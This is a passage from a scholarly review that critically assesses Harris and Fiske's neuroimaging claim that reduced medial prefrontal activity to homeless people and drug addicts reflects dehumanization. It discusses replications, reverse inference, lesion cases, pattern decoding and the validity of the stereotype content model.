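*Differences in Explicit Stereotype Activation among Social Groups* (Yang, White and colleagues, 2020) used EEG to study all four quadrants in China. Participants saw the name of a group, then a word, and decided whether the word matched the group's cultural stereotype. For the quadrant that includes beggars and drug addicts, they responded more slowly to matching words, by 48 milliseconds among 58 students and by 62 milliseconds among the 19 whose EEG the researchers analysed. For the other three quadrants, they usually responded faster to matching words.

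About 200 milliseconds after the word appeared, matching words also produced a larger signal than other words, but only for the low-low groups. Yang and colleagues interpret this as extra attention to something negative or threatening. The experiment suggests that people process stereotypes of these groups differently, but it does not test the missing mPFC response. The researchers did not try to trace the signals to that region, and the task measured associations between words and groups, not whether participants were thinking about a mind.

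Yang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody else had replicated Harris and Fiske's findings. This is true only of the full pattern, in which groups from three quadrants of the stereotype content model activate the mPFC and groups from the fourth do not. Krendl had already reported a smaller response to homeless people at the mPFC location from Harris and Fiske's 2006 study.

Delplanque and Van Overwalle did predict the full pattern, in which the mPFC helps represent every quadrant except the low-low one. They tested this with a method called repetition suppression. When people encounter the same information twice in a row, a brain region that stores it often responds less the second time. Participants read a neutral sentence about a group, followed by a stereotypical sentence about either the same group or a different one. If a region represents the group itself, its response should fall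 more when the group repeats.

The researchers found no such drop in the mPFC for any quadrant. Their clearest evidence of suppression came from the right superior temporal sulcus, for rich and poor people. They found no stable representation of welfare recipients, the group low in both warmth and competence, and describe this as consistent with Harris and Fiske. But they found none for military people either, who scored highest on both traits, so the null result can't be a sign of dehumanization for welfare recipients alone.

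It is not strong evidence against Harris and Fiske either. Suppression measures only whether a response changes, so a region that responded strongly to both sentences would show no suppression. The study was also small. Fifteen people read about military people and welfare recipients, and fifteen others read about the rich and the poor. The researchers calculated that the study had 80 per cent power only for differences of at least 0.76 standard deviations within each set of participants. The task also prompted people to think about minds, since one of the sentences described welfare recipients as only pretending to look for a job.

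### What a convincing replication would need

None of these experiments repeats the 2006 study with the same photographs, the same question and a much larger sample. Krendl's comes closest to testing the 2006 study's central comparison, and it makes a weaker ventral response to homeless people more believable. The claim that only low-low groups produce this weaker response has much less support, because Krendl's controls were not members of other stigmatized groups, and Dricu and colleagues found the clearest difference between the ingroup and all the outgroups.

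A replication could keep Harris and Fiske's choice of emotions but preregister its analysis, use other data to define the brain region, and compare the disgust groups directly with the pity groups. For 90 per cent power at the .05 threshold, it would need about 44 people if the true difference were 0.5 standard deviations, and about 120 if it were 0.3.

Showing that the response is absent would take a different test. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a response counts as none, then show that the confidence interval lies entirely below that size. With ten people, the interval for a typical voxel is about 1.4 standard deviations wide, far too wide to distinguish no response from a substantial one.

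## Whether mind perception can be read off the medial prefrontal cortex

Even if a large replication confirmed that the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC) responds less to photographs of homeless people and drug addicts than to photographs of other people, researchers would still have to show that a weaker response means viewers aren't considering the person's mind. Whether they can infer this depends on how often people consider a mind without the mPFC responding, and on what else makes it respond.

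### From activity to a mental process

In most imaging experiments, researchers give people a task that requires some mental process and see which brain regions respond. In a reverse inference, they infer the mental process from the brain activity. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data* (2006), described an epidemic of such reasoning in his field. As he set it out, researchers usually find a region active in their experiment, note that other experiments found it active when people used a certain process, and conclude that their own participants were using that process. This fails as a deduction because other processes may activate the region too.

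Poldrack still thought such reasoning could provide evidence, and he used Bayes' rule to calculate how much. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the rule is

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) ÷ [P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)].

P(process) is the prior probability that people were using the process, as estimated before looking at the scan. It depends on the task. For example, a reading task makes language processing likely regardless of the scan.

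Poldrack's example was Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide at that location. Of the 869 comparisons that involved language, 166 found activity there, or 19.1 per cent. Of the 2,353 others, 199 did, or 8.5 per cent. With a prior of .5, the probability that people were using language, given activity in the cube, is

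0.191 × 0.5 ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69.

Activity therefore raises the odds from even to about 2.3 to 1. Statisticians call this multiplier the Bayes factor, and by convention treat values from 1 to 3 as weak evidence. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

### From silence to the absence of a process

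Harris and Fiske infer a lack of mind perception from a lack of mPFC activity, which is different from inferring mind perception from the presence of activity. The weak point of their argument is its assumption that considering a person's mind always activates the mPFC. If that is true, the argument is valid no matter how many other things activate the region.

To see how much depends on it, let *s* be the probability that a study detects mPFC activity when viewers consider a mind, and *f* the probability that it detects activity when they do not. Doré, Zerubavel and Ochsner (2015), in *Social cognitive neuroscience*, call the corresponding properties of a brain region reliability and specificity. If *p* is the prior probability that viewers considered a mind, Bayes' rule gives

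P(no mind considered | silence) = (1 − f) × (1 − p) ÷ [(1 − f) × (1 − p) + (1 − s) × p].

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration, and each row starts from even odds.

| Study detects activity when viewers consider a mind | Study detects activity when they do not | Probability of mind perception after activity | Probability of no mind perception after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
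| 60% | 20% | 75% | 67% |
| 60% | 5% | 92% | 70% |
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 94% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% | 91% |

In the first row, finding no mPFC activity raises the probability that viewers considered no mind from 50 to only 67 per cent, because the study misses four in ten cases of mind perception. A more specific region, as in the second row, makes activity much better evidence of mind perception, but it hardly improves the inference from finding no activity. Raising the detection rate to 95 per cent makes finding no activity strong evidence that viewers considered no mind, even in the last row, where the region responds half the time for unrelated reasons. The common objection that the mPFC does many things therefore weakens this inference much less than missed responses do.

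Poldrack's counts show that a lack of activity in a brain region can be weak evidence that a mental process is absent. Four in five language comparisons showed no activity in Broca's area. If people were equally likely to be using language or not, finding no activity there would raise the probability that they were not using it from 50 to only 53 per cent.

Harris and Fiske support their "always" with a list of experiments in which social tasks activated the mPFC. Such a list cannot establish a detection rate, because it leaves out experiments in which people thought about minds and the region did not activate. A better guide is *Social, self, (situational), and affective processes in medial prefrontal cortex (MPFC)* (2019), in which Lieberman, Straccia and colleagues divide the mPFC by height into dorsal, anterior and ventral parts. The 2006 peaks lay between 1 and 7 millimetres below the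 standard horizontal plane, which puts them low in the anterior part, although many researchers would call that location ventral.

Of the 11 meta-analyses of social cognition that Lieberman and colleagues found, ten reported effects in the dorsal part of the medial prefrontal cortex and nine in the anterior part. But one of these analyses looked separately at six kinds of task that require working out what somebody thinks, and the dorsal part responded in all six while the anterior part responded in only three. People can evidently reason about minds without a detectable response where Harris and Fiske found one. Mitchell and colleagues' students did so when they guessed the opinions of a dissimilar stranger.

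The detection rate also depends on the experiment. With ten participants and a threshold of .01, a study detects even a large response only about 30 per cent of the time. If the mPFC never responded without mind perception, *f* would be the 1 per cent false-alarm rate that the threshold allows for a single voxel. Finding no response would then raise the probability that viewers did not consider a mind from 50 to 59 per cent.

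Even odds may also be too high a starting probability that people did not consider a pictured person's mind. If they normally do so four times in five, a lack of detected medial prefrontal activation in the first row's study raises the probability that they did not from 20 to 33 per cent. With a 95 per cent detection rate, it would rise to 80 per cent. Harris and Fiske could answer that their theory predicted which groups would produce no detectable activation, which is a reason to assume that people consider those groups' minds less often than four times in five.

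This argument assumes that the medial prefrontal cortex did not respond at all. Evidence since 2006 points to a smaller response, which a drop in any one of the region's other functions could also produce, so those functions become relevant again.

### What else activates the region

Lieberman and colleagues wanted to know what each part of the medial prefrontal cortex contributes, rather than which tasks activate it. They reviewed studies of brain damage, magnetic brain stimulation, and decoding mental states from brain activity, along with an automated database of more than 10,000 imaging studies. For each part, they graded the overall evidence linking it to five kinds of mental process.

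| Process | Dorsal | Anterior | Ventral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding other people | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Thinking about oneself | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Judging value or reward | None | Strong | Strong |
| Feeling emotion | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Remembering or imagining events | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |

The anterior part, where the 2006 peaks lay, is strongly linked to the self and to value, but only weakly to understanding others. Some of the best causal evidence that the mPFC matters for judging people comes from magnetic stimulation, which can change trait judgments and stop people from applying stereotypes. But those experiments targeted the dorsal part, and magnetic stimulation cannot reach the ventral part.

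Lieberman and colleagues used the database to estimate how likely activity in each part of the medial prefrontal cortex was to come from a study of a given topic, starting from even odds. The probability, averaged across the anterior part, was .62 for the self, .61 for value, .61 for emotion and .60 for social topics. For the word "mind" it was .64. These figures correspond to Bayes factors of 1.5 to 1.8, so activity there is weak evidence for any of these processes and hardly favours one over another. The categories are also coarse, because software assigns the topics from the words in each article, and a study that uses the word "social" need not involve thinking about minds.

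Researchers can also interpret the same activity in different ways. Harris and Fiske list a 2001 experiment by Greene and colleagues on personal and impersonal moral dilemmas, and count its mPFC activity as a sign of social cognition. Poldrack notes that Greene and colleagues had used that activity, along with activity in two other regions, to infer that personal dilemmas engage emotion.

Value is perhaps the most serious alternative to mind perception as an explanation for mPFC activity. Doré and colleagues describe responses in and around the ventral mPFC to sweet drinks, money, attractive faces and desirable consumer goods. In the largest meta-analysis of value that Lieberman and colleagues discuss, activity tended to peak near the border between the anterior and ventral mPFC, close to the 2006 peaks. If activity in this region reflects how much a viewer values a stimulus, a person from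 a despised group should produce a smaller response even when the viewer has considered that person's mind.

A value signal would also explain why money and a sports car were the only objects that activated the mPFC. Harris and Fiske attributed this to participants thinking of an enviable owner, but a region that tracks value should respond to such objects whether or not participants think of an owner.

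Value explains other results less well. The space shuttle and the Princeton tiger statue made students proud but produced no detectable mPFC response. In the 2007 experiment by Harris, McClure and colleagues, mPFC activity differed between positive and negative people but not between positive and negative objects. Krendl, Moran and Ambady found more activity for people who had caused their own homelessness, even though these people aroused more disgust. Value may explain only part of the 2006 difference.

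The difficulty extends beyond this one experiment. Koski, McHaney and colleagues (2020) write in *Reconsidering longstanding assumptions about the role of medial prefrontal cortex (MPFC)* that the psychological meaning of mPFC activity when people evaluate others remains poorly understood. They point to confounds, small samples and mixed results.

Harris and Fiske made a second reverse inference when they took activity in the insula as a sign of disgust. *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* (Poldrack, 2011) includes a map of 3,489 studies in which the front of the insula is among the regions that respond most often. According to Amodio and Cikara, it responds to many kinds of significant event, including other people's pain. Insula activity on its own is therefore poor evidence of disgust. This problem mattered less here because participants said they felt disgusted by 64 per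 cent of the low-low photographs.

### The question about feelings

Another problem is that the 2006 task asked participants about their own feelings, and examining one's feelings can activate the mPFC by itself. Ochsner (2004) showed this by asking 13 people to look at photographs and judge their own emotional response, the emotional state of the central figure, or whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. Both kinds of emotional judgment activated the mPFC. The mPFC response to athletes, rich people and elderly people might therefore show that students were thinking about themselves.

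In the experiment on objects, participants also chose an emotion, but the mPFC hardly responded, so making that choice is not enough to activate it reliably.

But that experiment gave the region less chance to respond. It showed two pictures per emotion, three times each for four seconds, while the experiment on people showed twelve photographs per quadrant, once each for six seconds. Different students took part, and Harris and Fiske did not directly compare responses to people and objects. People may also examine their feelings more closely when another person causes them, and pictures of objects cannot control for that additional self-reflection. A student who envies a rich man may think about her own prospects, but few people reflect on their lives after seeing a collapsed building.

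The students' answers make it unlikely that some groups activated the mPFC more because choosing an emotion for them took more deliberation. Students chose the predicted emotion 52 per cent of the time for envied groups, 64 per cent for groups expected to elicit disgust, 70 per cent for those expected to elicit pride, and 83 per cent for pitied groups. If deliberation drove the response, homeless people and drug addicts, who were expected to elicit disgust, should have produced more activity than elderly people, who were expected to elicit pity, but they produced less.

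Later experiments are better evidence that the question about feelings did not create the difference. Harris and Fiske's 2007 experiment and Krendl's used other questions and still found a smaller response.

The comparison with the cross on the black screen causes a different problem. The mPFC is unusually active when people lie idle in a scanner and let their minds wander, and their thoughts may well turn to themselves and people they know. During the twelve seconds between photographs, a student might have been thinking about a roommate. If a photograph produces no more activity than this, it shows only that the photograph engaged the mPFC no more than daydreaming does, not that the region was inactive. Comparing one group of people with another avoids this problem because the resting signal is the same for both and cancels out.

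### Reasoning about minds after medial frontal damage

If a person can lose much of the mPFC and still understand what others are thinking, the region cannot be essential for mind perception. Bird, Castelli and colleagues studied such a person in *The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on 'Theory of Mind'* (2004). G.T., a 62-year-old retired teacher, had had a rare stroke that destroyed much of the inner surface of both frontal lobes, including many of the places where imaging studies had found activity when people reasoned about minds. The stroke left her with poor memory and serious difficulty planning, and she would sometimes cook dinner for children who had long since left home.

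Bird and colleagues gave her five tests of social understanding, most of which had activated the medial frontal lobes of healthy people in scanning experiments.

| Test | G.T.'s score | Average of the healthy comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Putting pictures in order when the story depends on what a character thinks | 3 of 3 | Not given |
| Explaining bluffs, mistakes, persuasion and white lies | 16 of 16 | Not given |
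| Recognizing embarrassment after an accidental breach of manners | 10 of 14 | 13.3 |
| Spotting a tactless remark | 8 of 10 | 9.5 |
| Choosing a description of triangles that seem to trick or surprise each other | 2 of 4 | 3.0 |

G.T. scored significantly lower than healthy people only on embarrassment. In one story, Sandra wheels a full trolley into a checkout lane for ten items or fewer. G.T. said that Sandra would not be embarrassed because she had made an honest mistake. This answer is unusual, but G.T. reached it by considering what Sandra knew and intended.

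According to the 2006 paper's abstract, earlier studies show the mPFC to be "necessary for social cognition". G.T.'s results, published two years earlier, count against that. Baird, Dewar and colleagues later tested three more patients with medial frontal damage, who performed as well as healthy people on a task about social situations but had trouble recognizing fear in faces.

However, Harris and Fiske's argument does not require the mPFC to be necessary for thinking about minds. A car can stop without brake lights, but if the bulbs work, unlit brake lights are good evidence that the driver is not braking. The mPFC could likewise respond whenever a healthy person thinks about a mind, even if the thinking depends on other regions. Bird and colleagues suggest that people may need the region to learn about minds in childhood, and that it may go on responding in adults who no longer depend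 on it. They also consider whether the surviving tissue was enough, whether other parts of the network took over, and whether the region matters mainly in new and fast-moving situations.

The tests are also limited because they all asked G.T. to explain or judge what someone was thinking or doing, whereas Harris and Fiske's claim is about what people do unprompted. Bird and colleagues noticed that she rarely started a conversation, and they suspected a slight blunting of empathy. Someone who answers perfectly when asked about a mind might seldom think of one otherwise, and questions would never reveal this. The triangles test came closest to a spontaneous measure, but G.T. still chose from written descriptions, and Bird and colleagues acknowledge that four items could easily miss a mild impairment.

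Other patients show how well the brain can compensate. Lieberman and colleagues describe five people who did badly on a standard test of reasoning about minds soon after surgery that damaged the dorsal mPFC, but no longer did badly three months later. Commenting on similar cases, Discover's *Rethinking The Brain's Mind Modules* asks why slightly lower activity on one side of the brain should matter if people manage with none there. The same question could apply to a somewhat smaller response to a photograph.

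### When the inference is sound

Some reviewers now dismiss reverse inference as a fallacy, which Poldrack (2013) regrets, since he never called it wholly fallacious. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, defends a version that holds the task fixed. Poldrack's database mixed thousands of tasks, so a region could look unspecific because it responds to pain in one experiment and to arithmetic in another. If participants are looking at photographs, those responses are irrelevant, and the inference depends on how specific the region is within that task.

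Holding the task fixed can make a large difference to an inference from activity. In the first row of the illustrative table, the region responded 20 per cent of the time without mind perception. If that figure were only 2 per cent in a particular task, activity would raise the probability of mind perception to 97 per cent instead of 75. But if the region were inactive, the probability of no mind perception would still be only 71 per cent. Holding the task fixed therefore supports an inference from inactivity only if there is also evidence that the region rarely fails to respond when mind perception occurs in that task.

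The 2006 experiments partly meet Hutzler's standard. Participants did the same task throughout, and the mPFC responded to objects for one of the four emotions, which gives a rough idea of how often it responds when there is no mind to consider. The experiments don't show how often it fails to respond when there is a mind to consider. It did respond to all three other kinds of group, but counting these as successes assumes that participants considered those people's minds, which nobody measured separately. A researcher could measure this by stopping the task at random moments and asking participants what they had just been thinking.

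Another defence, which philosophers call likelihoodist, leaves out the prior and compares only how likely the result is under each of two hypotheses. A scan then does not have to establish a mental process on its own, and it can favour one explanation over another even if the region has many functions. In the illustrative table, a lack of activation is twice as likely without mind perception as with it in the first row (80 per cent against 40), and 16 times as likely in the third (80 against 5).

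The strength of the evidence for Harris and Fiske's explanation depends on which alternative it is compared with. A reliably smaller response to homeless people would be good evidence against the idea that people respond to all social groups alike, especially as Harris and Fiske predicted it. But viewers might instead notice a homeless man's mind and care less about him, or find less in him that relates to themselves. We would expect a smaller response in those cases too, so the result barely favours Harris and Fiske's explanation over these alternatives.

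Henson (2006) recommends deciding between such explanations by looking for qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain. If viewers overlook a homeless man's mind, the temporoparietal junction and superior temporal sulcus should also respond less, since they belong to the social-cognition network. If viewers merely value him less, the difference should appear in the anterior mPFC and in reward regions deeper in the brain, while the rest of the social-cognition network should respond as usual. Harris and Fiske (2006) report results for the mPFC, insula and amygdala but not for the temporoparietal junction.

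Poldrack recommends combining scans with behavioural evidence that raises or lowers the prior probability of the mental process. One example is Harris and Fiske's 2011 finding that students used fewer mental-state verbs for people stereotyped as low in both warmth and competence. Suppose, as an illustration, that this finding made the absence of mind perception three times as likely as its presence. A scan showing no medial prefrontal activation, with a Bayes factor of 2, would then raise the odds of absence to 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, and unfamiliarity with homeless people could have affected both.

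### Decoding patterns of activity

The comparisons so far measure whether a region's activity goes up or down. Multivoxel pattern analysis measures how activity is distributed within the region. Imagine two voxels that respond at levels 3 and 1 when someone considers a stranger's tastes, and at 1 and 3 when the same person guesses the stranger's age. The average is 2 in both cases, so a standard contrast finds no difference, even though the pattern has reversed. To detect such differences, researchers train a program called a classifier on some of the scans and use it to label the rest by task. If it does better than chance, the pattern contains information about which task the person was doing.

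The method has already revealed differences in how people think about groups. Amodio and Cikara describe an experiment in which participants judged Black and White people either on athleticism, a racially stereotyped trait, or on whether they might become friends. Patterns in the mPFC reflected racial differences in the stereotype judgments, while patterns in the nearby orbitofrontal cortex reflected differences in the friendship judgments. Courtney and Meyer (2020) scanned 43 people as they thought about themselves, five close friends or relatives, five acquaintances and five celebrities. In the mPFC, the patterns for these 16 people appeared to cluster. Patterns in a region can evidently reflect distinctions between people that its average activity does not show.

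For thoughts about other minds, the most informative activity patterns are in the dorsal mPFC. Lieberman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants inferred a person's emotion either from the person's face or from the situation the person was in, with the person out of view. A classifier trained on brain activity from the face trials could identify the emotions in the situation trials, and vice versa, only when it used activity in the dorsal mPFC. Since the faces and situations had little in common visually, the pattern probably reflected the emotion participants attributed to the person.

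In another experiment, actors tried to feel various emotions. Activity patterns in the dorsal mPFC differed between emotions that usually involve another person's mind, such as jealousy, and those that do not, such as physical disgust. This supports Harris and Fiske's idea that disgust need not involve thinking about another person's mind, but the relevant signal was higher in the mPFC than the peaks they reported in 2006. Because the actors felt physical disgust, the experiment doesn't show whether disgust at a person works the same way.

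Decoding could test the 2006 claim more directly than average activity does. Researchers could show participants photographs of ordinary strangers and train a classifier to distinguish judgments of the strangers' food preferences from judgments of their age. They could then apply it while participants look at homeless people and other groups without being told to think about anyone's mind. If viewers overlook homeless people's minds, the classifier should find that their responses to homeless people resemble the age judgments. A study that Lieberman and colleagues cite suggests that this could work for spontaneous thoughts. A pattern in the ventral mPFC that distinguished deliberate positive imaginings from negative ones also predicted whether people's thoughts at rest were positive or negative.

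A classifier can assign brain activity only to the categories researchers give it, and it can rely on any difference between them. If judging food preferences is harder than judging age, it may learn to detect effort instead of mind perception. It may also miss unusual forms of mind perception, such as wondering whether a man in a doorway is dangerous. Before treating a negative result as evidence that viewers ignored a homeless man's mind, researchers would have to show that the same classifier detects mind perception when they ask viewers what he would like to eat.

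## Whether low warmth and low competence are what matters

Harris and Fiske predicted that only groups low in both warmth and competence would fail to engage the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC). But homeless people and drug addicts share more than these two stereotypes. Most are poor, many are in bad health, and a lot of people dislike them. If one of these explains how viewers respond, the stereotype content model correctly predicted which groups would fail to engage the mPFC but was wrong about why.

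The 2006 experiment cannot show whether low warmth and low competence are what matters, because Harris and Fiske chose the photographs by the emotions they aroused and did not ask participants how warm or competent the people in them seemed. The experiment therefore links the brain response to disgust, and the link to warmth and competence comes only from the stereotype content model. In the 2011 scan, participants did rate warmth, but mPFC activity did not vary with those ratings.

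### Support from other countries

The model has held up well as a description of stereotypes. *Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021) is a joint paper that proponents of five competing models of social judgment, including Fiske, wrote to settle their differences. It reports that the model's findings generalize to about 50 countries and to stereotypes from as far back as the 1930s. In most societies, people rate refugees and homeless people low on both warmth and competence. In *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Germany in Terms of Warmth and Competence* (Asbrock, 2010), 82 German students sorted 29 groups into five clusters, which covered all four combinations of high and low warmth and competence.

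According to Abele and colleagues, groups spread across all four quadrants mainly in unequal countries with moderate conflict. In the most equal and peaceful countries, nearly everyone counts as part of the ingroup except a few outcasts, and in the most conflict-ridden countries, people divide sharply into "us" and "them". In both cases warmth and competence tend to rise together, so groups differ more along a single dimension from bad to good. Warmth and competence may be becoming more closely linked in China too. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of .585 across 41 groups, while two earlier Chinese studies had found nonsignificant correlations of .12 and .18.

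The same group can also fall in different quadrants in different samples. In the American surveys of 2002, respondents rated poor people and welfare recipients low in both warmth and competence. The Chinese students in Ji and colleagues' study grouped them with elderly and disabled people, whom they saw as warm but incompetent. The cluster these students rated low on both dimensions included terrorists, sex workers and urban management officers. People have good reason to wonder what a terrorist intends, so it would be surprising if they overlooked the minds of everyone in this quadrant.

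These differences make it possible to test whether a group's quadrant determines the brain response. If it does, photographs of poor people should produce a weaker mPFC response in American viewers than in Chinese viewers. If poverty itself matters, the response should be similar in both countries.

### Do the questionnaires measure two things?

A more basic worry is that the ratings behind the map may not measure warmth and competence properly. Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, reanalysed 107 datasets with 31,673 English-speaking and German participants. For each of the 1,093 groups or other targets that people had rated, they tested whether the answers fitted the equation

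answer = starting point + weight × dimension + error.

Items such as "friendly" measure the dimension of warmth, and items such as "capable" measure the dimension of competence. An item's starting point is the answer people tend to give when the dimension is at zero, and its weight is how strongly the answer depends on the dimension. The two-dimensional model fitted acceptably for only 382 targets, or about 35 per cent.

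Comparing the average warmth of two groups also requires the weights and starting points to be the same for both groups, at least for enough of the items. If people hesitate to call a homeless man "confident" because of his circumstances, he will get a lower competence score than someone they judge equally competent. Only 125 targets, or 11.4 per cent, met the conditions for comparing averages.

The scales had average reliabilities above .8 out of 1, but this shows only that the items within each scale are correlated. They could be correlated because they all reflect a general opinion of the group. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* (2017) argues that ratings of competence, morality and sociability share a large amount of variation, which reflects how favourably people view the group overall. If so, the groups rated low in both warmth and competence may be the least liked, and a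 brain region that responds to value would respond less to them for that reason.

Friehs and colleagues do not conclude that all research on the model is invalid. They note that small samples can affect how well such equations fit, and that they did not test rival models in the same way. Large differences probably survive these problems. In the 2002 survey, the low-low cluster scored more than two points lower on competence than the cluster that included rich people, and only a very large bias could produce that gap on a five-point scale. The same clusters differed by less than one point on warmth. In another set of ratings, from *Affective and Cognitive Orientations in Intergroup Perception* (2017), the only negative scores were the competence scores of low-low groups. Low warmth may therefore distinguish these groups less than the model's name for the quadrant suggests.

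Survey participants also report how society views a group, while a scanner records how one person responds to it. Kotzur, Veit and colleagues (2020), in *"Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not"*, found that ratings depend on whether researchers ask for society's view or the participant's own, and on where the group lies on the map of warmth and competence. A student who knows the stereotype of homeless people but does not share it may respond differently to photographs of them than a student who does share it.

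### Status and beliefs as rivals to warmth

Surveys that ask about warmth and competence cannot show whether people would think of those dimensions unprompted. In *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) therefore asked 4,451 participants across seven studies to judge how similar groups were to each other, without telling them what kind of similarity to consider. The researchers then looked for the dimensions that best predicted these judgments.

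Socioeconomic success, which Koch and colleagues call agency, was the best predictor. Beliefs, on a scale from conservative to progressive, came second. Warmth, which they call communion, depended on where a group stood on these two dimensions and did not appear as a dimension of its own.

According to later work by the same researchers, people see a group as warmer if its status and beliefs resemble their own, and beliefs count for more than status. People tend to trust groups whose level of power matches how powerful they themselves feel. One consequence is that people agree less about how warm groups are than about their competence or beliefs, which *Groups' warmth is a personal matter* (2020), a collaboration between supporters of the two models, found among 2,356 people on four continents.

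This affects how Harris and Fiske's results can be interpreted. If a group seems cold because it is unlike the viewer, then a Princeton student's rating of a homeless man's warmth is partly a rating of dissimilarity. The low-warmth, low-competence quadrant would then contain people who are both poor and unlike the viewer, and the theory would predict much the same brain response as the similarity explanation. Their predictions might differ for viewers who have little status themselves. Such viewers should find homeless people warmer than Princeton students do, and might show a stronger response to photographs of homeless people.

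In *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (2022), Nicolas, Bai and Fiske used a different open method, which gave warmth a larger role. They asked 400 Americans to consider six groups from a list of 43 and type six characteristics that came to mind for each. Software matched the answers to dictionaries of related words. Morality and sociability, the two parts of warmth, accounted for 18.5 and 16.2 per cent of the answers. Ability and assertiveness, the two parts of competence, accounted for 15.7 and 14.1 per cent. Status came up in 9 per cent and beliefs in 4.2 per cent. These shares overlap because some words count under more than one heading.

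People also mentioned things that neither model covers, including emotions (9.3 per cent), appearance (7 per cent), health (4.8 per cent) and deviance from the norm (3.1 per cent). All of these could matter for homeless people and drug addicts. A viewer may think first of illness when looking at an addict, and the two-dimensional model does not include illness. In a later study in the same paper, adding open answers to rating scales improved predictions of people's attitudes to groups.

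Nicolas and colleagues included both homeless people and drug addicts in their list and made their data public, so anyone could count how often participants mentioned emotions or intentions for these groups compared with the other 41. The count would show whether the verb result from 2011 holds for many more groups. It would not be a pure test of spontaneous mind perception, because participants were asked to list characteristics and told that they need not believe them.

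Abele and colleagues propose reconciling the models by merging competence, agency and status into a "vertical" dimension, which concerns getting ahead, and warmth, communion and morality into a "horizontal" one, which concerns getting along. They treat beliefs as a third dimension that matters in some contexts. They suggest that the models disagree partly because they are based on different tasks. People comparing 40 or more groups at once need a quick way to organize society, which status and ideology provide, while people dealing with a single stranger need to know whether the stranger is friendly and honest. A more recent review, *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, lists six commonly used dimensions: morality, friendliness, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs.

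Homeless people fall at the bottom of the vertical dimension, whatever researchers call it. The horizontal dimension is harder to apply to them because it combines judgments of friendliness and trustworthiness, which can differ. A viewer may consider a homeless man friendly but untrustworthy, or the reverse, and the label "low warmth, low competence" does not distinguish between these views.

### Testing the combination

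Harris and Fiske's claim requires warmth and competence to work in combination. Coldness alone should not remove the mPFC response, since rich people produced one, and neither should incompetence alone, since elderly people did too. Statisticians call such a pattern an interaction. Using each emotion to stand for the response to its quadrant, the interaction is

pride − envy − pity + disgust.

The result is zero if warmth and competence each add a fixed amount to the response, and negative if either one is enough to produce a full response, as the theory predicts.

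Harris and Fiske did not report this test, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. Using the highest t values from their larger set of voxels, the interaction is 4.03 − 4.89 − 4.39 + 3.06 = −2.19. Calculated the same way, the difference is 1.47 between competent and incompetent groups and 0.47 between warm and cold groups. The interaction is the largest of the three in magnitude and has the predicted sign, which favours the theory.

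Biased voxel selection would also produce this pattern, because it inflates the values for pride, envy and pity but not the one for disgust. If it added 1 to each of those three, it would account for −1 of the −2.19. Even without this correction, if the responses varied equally and correlated at .5 across participants, the interaction would have a t of only about −1.55, which is not significant with ten people.

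*The neural representation of stereotype content* (Collins, Zhu and Rateau, 2024) tested more directly whether people process the two dimensions separately. The researchers asked 36 French speakers to rate 20 groups, including nurses, accountants and homeless people, on traits related to warmth or competence. The experiment used serial dependence, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards whatever they have just judged. The researchers divided the difference between ratings on successive trials by the difference between ratings on trials further apart, so a ratio below 1 indicates drift.

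| How the two groups compare | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Similar in both warmth and competence | 0.87 |
| Similar only on the dimension the participant is rating | 0.94 |
| Similar only on the other dimension | 0.95 |
| Different in both | 0.97 |

The drift was reliably stronger when the groups were similar in both warmth and competence, and groups similar in only one did not differ significantly from groups similar in neither. If people judged warmth without regard to competence, a difference in competence should not have weakened the drift between equally warm groups.

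The EEG recordings gave a similar result. Between about 200 and 600 milliseconds after a group's name appeared, patterns of activity were more alike for groups in the same quadrant than for groups in different quadrants. Groups that matched only on warmth or only on competence produced patterns no more alike than groups that matched on neither. Collins and colleagues conclude that warmth and competence are not separable in people's judgments or in the brain.

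The brain result could also come from repeated names. To measure similarity within a quadrant, the researchers split its trials at random into two halves. Each name appeared about 20 times, so both halves contained the same few names, while different quadrants contained different ones. Reading the word "nurse" twice should produce similar brain activity whatever the reader thinks of nurses. Comparing different groups from the same quadrant would remove this problem. The result for judgments does not depend on brain activity, though the differences were small (Cohen's d between 0.15 and 0.21).

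If Collins and colleagues are right, their finding helps Harris and Fiske in one respect, because a theory about combinations of warmth and competence does not need the two dimensions to be separate. But Collins and colleagues used scalp recordings, which do not show whether the mPFC was involved, and they found distinct patterns for all the quadrants rather than a missing response for one.

### Dehumanization in other quadrants

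The theory also predicts that people do not dehumanize groups outside the low-low quadrant. Other theories that Harris and Fiske review in the 2006 paper cover more groups. According to one, people credit every outgroup with less humanity than their own group, and according to another, they exclude groups that act outside society's norms. Harris and Fiske also cite the original United States Constitution, which counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a person.

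Blatant dehumanization clearly extends beyond groups stereotyped as low in both warmth and competence. Nazi propaganda called Jews parasites, although the stereotype of Jews as competent but cold belongs in the envy quadrant. Infrahumanization also extends beyond these groups, since it applies to outgroups in general.

The best evidence that dehumanized perception is specific to low-warmth, low-competence groups is the 2011 writing experiment, in which students used fewer mental-state verbs only for people from those groups. However, the envied people in that experiment were a businesswoman and a rich man, whose position many students might hope to reach. The result may not extend to an envied ethnic minority, which outsiders cannot join and may see as a threat.

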